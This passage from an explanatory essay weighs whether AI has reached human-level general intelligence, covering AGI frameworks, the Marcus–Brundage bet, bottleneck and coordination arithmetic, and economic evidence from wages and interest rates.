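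Chen and his colleagues say that autonomy, speed, efficiency and profitability are not part of intelligence, and that company leaders confuse matters by judging AI on what makes money. The definition in OpenAI's 2018 charter includes autonomy and economic value, so someone could accept the whole argument and still deny that AI has met that standard. In *Turing cycles* (2026), a blogger replied that human-level intelligence is a loose collection of related abilities, so AI has reached it in one sense but not in another.

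### Scales and pass marks

In 2005, Nils Nilsson, an AI pioneer at Stanford, suggested an alternative to the yes-or-no question. Under his employment test, AI is fully human-level when machines can do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay. Until then, the share of those jobs that machines can do acceptably measures its progress. Nilsson had in mind general systems that could learn any of thousands of jobs, not a separate machine for each.

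Nilsson's standard of acceptable work is close to what coverage requires, but he counted whole jobs. In August 2026 Anthropic's head of economics wrote that AI did not systematically handle all the tasks of any job, which would put Nilsson's measure at about zero, as it was in 2005. Counting tasks would show the progress since 2005, but researchers would have to decide how much weight to give each one.

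*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 framework by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, classifies AI systems as narrow or general, depending on how many things they can do, and separately rates how well they perform.

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| Expert | At least as good as the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
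| Virtuoso | At least as good as the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than every human |

Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of 2023 as general but only emerging, the lowest level of AGI in their framework. Someone using this framework could agree with Agüera y Arcas that AGI arrived years ago and add that it arrived at that lowest level. Morris and colleagues also use a separate scale for autonomy, from AI as a tool to AI as an independent agent.

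The framework is harder to apply to a system that is very good at some tasks and poor at others. Out of 100 tasks, a system might reach the 99th percentile of skilled adults on 30, the 60th percentile on another 30, and fall below the median on the remaining 40. To be competent and general, it has to reach the median on "most" tasks. It does so on 60, so it passes if "most" means more than half and fails if it means three quarters. OpenAI's definition has the same problem with "most", but here readers can at least look at the scores behind the label.

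Astra's results are similarly uneven. AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, checked Astra against the tests of general intelligence that researchers have proposed since Turing. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, which consists of extremely hard mathematics problems, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, the test of office processes. For Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace test, which requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain, the society had evidence only from earlier GPT models. Some other tests need a robot. To pass the coffee test, named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine must enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee.

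AGI Society concluded that no test of AGI is generally accepted. It also included the ten-task test that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of generative AI, used in his reply to Huang. This test has a pass mark of eight tasks. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* describes a bet that Marcus made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, on whether AI would be able to pass by the end of 2027. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if it can, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't. Both agreed that doing eight of the tasks would be strong evidence of general intelligence, as long as ten separate systems didn't do the work.

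They classify four of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film or learning a new video game, as needing only the abilities of ordinary adults. They say two need an expert: writing a persuasive legal brief with no invented cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. They place the other four at the limits of human ability. These are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and converting almost any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check.

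A system that could do everything on the list except those last four would score six and fail, as would nearly everyone who has ever lived. Very few well-educated adults could write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, yet Roytburg presents the list as a concrete version of what such an adult can do. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* also objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI.

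AI may pass anyway. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof suggests that the conversion task is within reach, although the bet requires success on 20 papers out of 20. The judges might also accept the solution itself as a Nobel-calibre discovery, even though there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics. AI would then need only the six easier tasks to win the bet, and would not have to write a good novel. The hardest remaining requirement might be something like never inventing a legal case.

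### Why a few uncovered tasks can matter so much

An agent might process an insurance claim in 20 steps, each depending on the one before. If it does each step correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets the whole claim right only about 36% of the time, by the same arithmetic as for Epoch's criteria. Another agent might do 19 steps perfectly but be unable to do the last, which is phoning the garage that repaired the car. Someone could call both agents 95% capable, but the second needs a person to make one phone call per claim, while the first needs a person to check all 20 steps, because the mistake could be in any of them.

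An agent that can find its own mistakes does much better. If the first agent caught and fixed half of its mistakes, it would get about 60% of claims right. To reach 90%, it would have to catch and fix nine out of ten.

The phone call is a bottleneck, as construction was for the building firm that designed instantly but still had to build. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, identifies three things that determine how much AI can speed up a field of research: the share of the tasks AI does, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. With the strongest bottlenecks, a project needs every task, and doing more of one can't make up for doing less of another. If AI takes over a share $s$ of the original working time and does that part $k$ times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

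$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}$$

| Share of the work AI does | AI is 10 times as fast | AI is 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.9 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 91 times |

Making AI a hundred times faster hardly helps a project when AI does half the work, but makes the project go almost ten times faster when AI does 99% of it. AI can improve for years with little effect on total output, then have a large effect once only a few tasks are left. Many bottlenecks are weaker than the formula assumes. A drug company can't skip clinical trials, but if AI predicts side effects well, the company might abandon bad drugs earlier and run fewer trials.

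Restrepo's (2025) chapter on economic growth after AGI describes where this could end. He assumes computers can do all economically valuable work, and distinguishes bottleneck work, which growth depends on, from supplementary work, which it doesn't. As computing power expands, the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work, while people may keep some supplementary work, which might include playing live piano in a restaurant.

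In Restrepo's model, a person's wage ends up equal to the value of the computing power needed to reproduce her work. If that computing power could earn $3 an hour doing something else, employers won't pay her much more than $3 an hour. Labour's share of national income falls toward zero, although total income keeps growing. These results depend on AI being able to do every valuable task, which is what people disagree about. They also describe the long run, so they don't give a date.

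### Coordination between agents

Insurance claims also pass between people. In *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, an essay for Google DeepMind's research institute, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue that AI's economic effects depend on two thresholds, competence (skill at individual tasks such as coding) and coordination (how well agents work together). Imas writes in a short summary that a single agent is the wrong thing to study, because the economy changes through competition between organisations.

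The insurance claim shows why coordination could matter. Suppose 20 different agents each do one step flawlessly, but each hand-off has a 1 in 20 chance of losing a detail the recipient needs. With 20 hand-offs, including delivery to the customer, the claim again comes out right only 36% of the time, even though every agent would get full marks if tested alone.

Coordination also limits how large a company can usefully become. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist because finding suppliers and agreeing on prices costs money, so employing someone is sometimes cheaper. But a firm gets harder to run as it grows, and it stops growing when organising one more activity internally would cost more than buying it from outside. One reason larger firms are harder to run is that more pairs of people may need to talk to each other. A group of $n$ people contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs,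 which is 45 for ten people and 4,950 for a hundred. Imas and colleagues think AI agents could become good enough at working together to overcome this limit, and that the economy would then look drastically different.

Their argument may explain why the broader economy has changed so little while AI has improved so quickly, but it is hard to check because in most tests one system does all the work. The Remote Labor Index now pairs each agent with a critic, which is only a small step toward testing an organisation. Agents that are copies of one model may also coordinate badly in a new way, since they could all misread an instruction identically and find nothing wrong with one another's work. Imas predicts that AI's effects will probably appear in wages before employment or market structure, which can be checked without a new test.

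### Do organisations set the pace?

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks the main delay will come from human organisations. In a conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he divides AI's spread into four stages: researchers build better models, companies turn them into products, the first users adopt those products, and organisations rebuild their work around them. He expects the last stage to take decades and says it has not really started even in programming.

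Narayanan's main example is electric power in factories. A steam-driven factory had one huge engine, with gears and belts carrying power to every machine. Owners first replaced the steam engine with electric power and changed nothing else, which didn't work. It took 40 years to develop a better arrangement, in which each machine got power where it was needed and the factory's layout followed the order of the work. This also required training and hiring people differently and writing new labour laws. He thinks companies that treat AI as a drop-in replacement for a worker are making the same mistake as the factory owners.

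This view is compatible with AI being powerful. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They could accept most of what Sequoia said about agents in early 2026 without expecting its conclusions about work to follow soon.

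The main reply is that better AI could remove the bottlenecks themselves. If AI does 19 steps of an insurance claim for almost nothing, the phone call becomes nearly the whole cost of the claim, and anyone who can automate phone calls has a large market. New companies don't have to reorganise, because they can start with AI doing most of the work, so a billion-dollar company run by one person would be important evidence, even if its value is a poor measure of how much work AI did. Unlike electric motors, AI can also help plan its own introduction.

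These replies are more convincing for bottlenecks that consist of difficult work than for a medical trial that has to follow patients for five years, or a law that requires a human signature. Narayanan says his framework applies unless something like recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, breaks the historical pattern. But he doesn't think any laboratory breakthrough would suddenly put everyone out of work.

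So far the evidence from programming favours him, since AI has increased the amount of code far more than the number of software releases. But coding agents have been good for only about a year, which is too short to distinguish a five-year delay from a 40-year one.

Financial markets offer another kind of evidence. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that AGI should show up in real (after-inflation) interest rates. If people expect to be much richer later, they have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer higher interest. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of expected growth adds about one point to real rates. If people expected the economy to grow by 10% a year, real rates would be near 10%.

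Real rates have risen by three or four percentage points since 2021, and Halperin attributes part of that to the money companies are spending on AI. But he also cites research by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US government bond yields have fallen on average by more than a tenth of a percentage point around major model releases. He takes this to mean that investors have been slightly disappointed.

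This is fairly good evidence that investors don't expect explosive growth, but poor evidence about whether AI has reached the human level, because AI could reach it and still raise growth only modestly if bottlenecks are strong. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected growth of just 3.5% even if AI surpassed people at most work. By Halperin's rule, that would add only about a percentage point to real rates, which other influences on rates could easily hide.

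### Disagreements about words and disagreements about facts

Halperin also ran a test. He asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, and it succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. Halperin calls this evidence against AGI, while Andreessen might call it a success. They would presumably agree about what happened but disagree about how much help a system can need and still count as human-level, so more tests of this kind wouldn't settle the disagreement.

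Much of the argument over the *Nature* comment is about how to use the phrase "general intelligence". Chen and his critics both know that models can win olympiad medals and that they invent facts, but they differ on whether to call that combination general intelligence. They also disagree about some things that researchers could measure, as do the economists and computer scientists debating what happens next.

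| Factual question | What would help settle it |
|---|---|
| Do small changes to a familiar problem hurt AI more than people? | Giving both the same altered problems |
| Can agents learn a job by keeping notes? | Comparing their mistakes in the third month with those in the first |
| Does AI affect wages before employment? | Payroll records for the occupations that use it most |
| Do organisations need decades to adapt? | Comparing new companies built around AI with older competitors |

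Calling current AI "AGI" can still have consequences. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once had terms that depended on AGI, so declaring its arrival could have affected what each company received. Quattrociocchi and colleagues worry that people who hear that AI is generally intelligent will trust it with decisions it can't yet make reliably. That worry is reasonable, since a manager who reads Huang's post might stop checking payroll done by AI.

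Marcus and Brundage disagreed about how fast AI would improve, but they limited the argument over definitions by agreeing in advance on ten tasks, a pass mark, and a budget of roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. A panel of judges would still have to decide what counts as a Pulitzer-calibre book.
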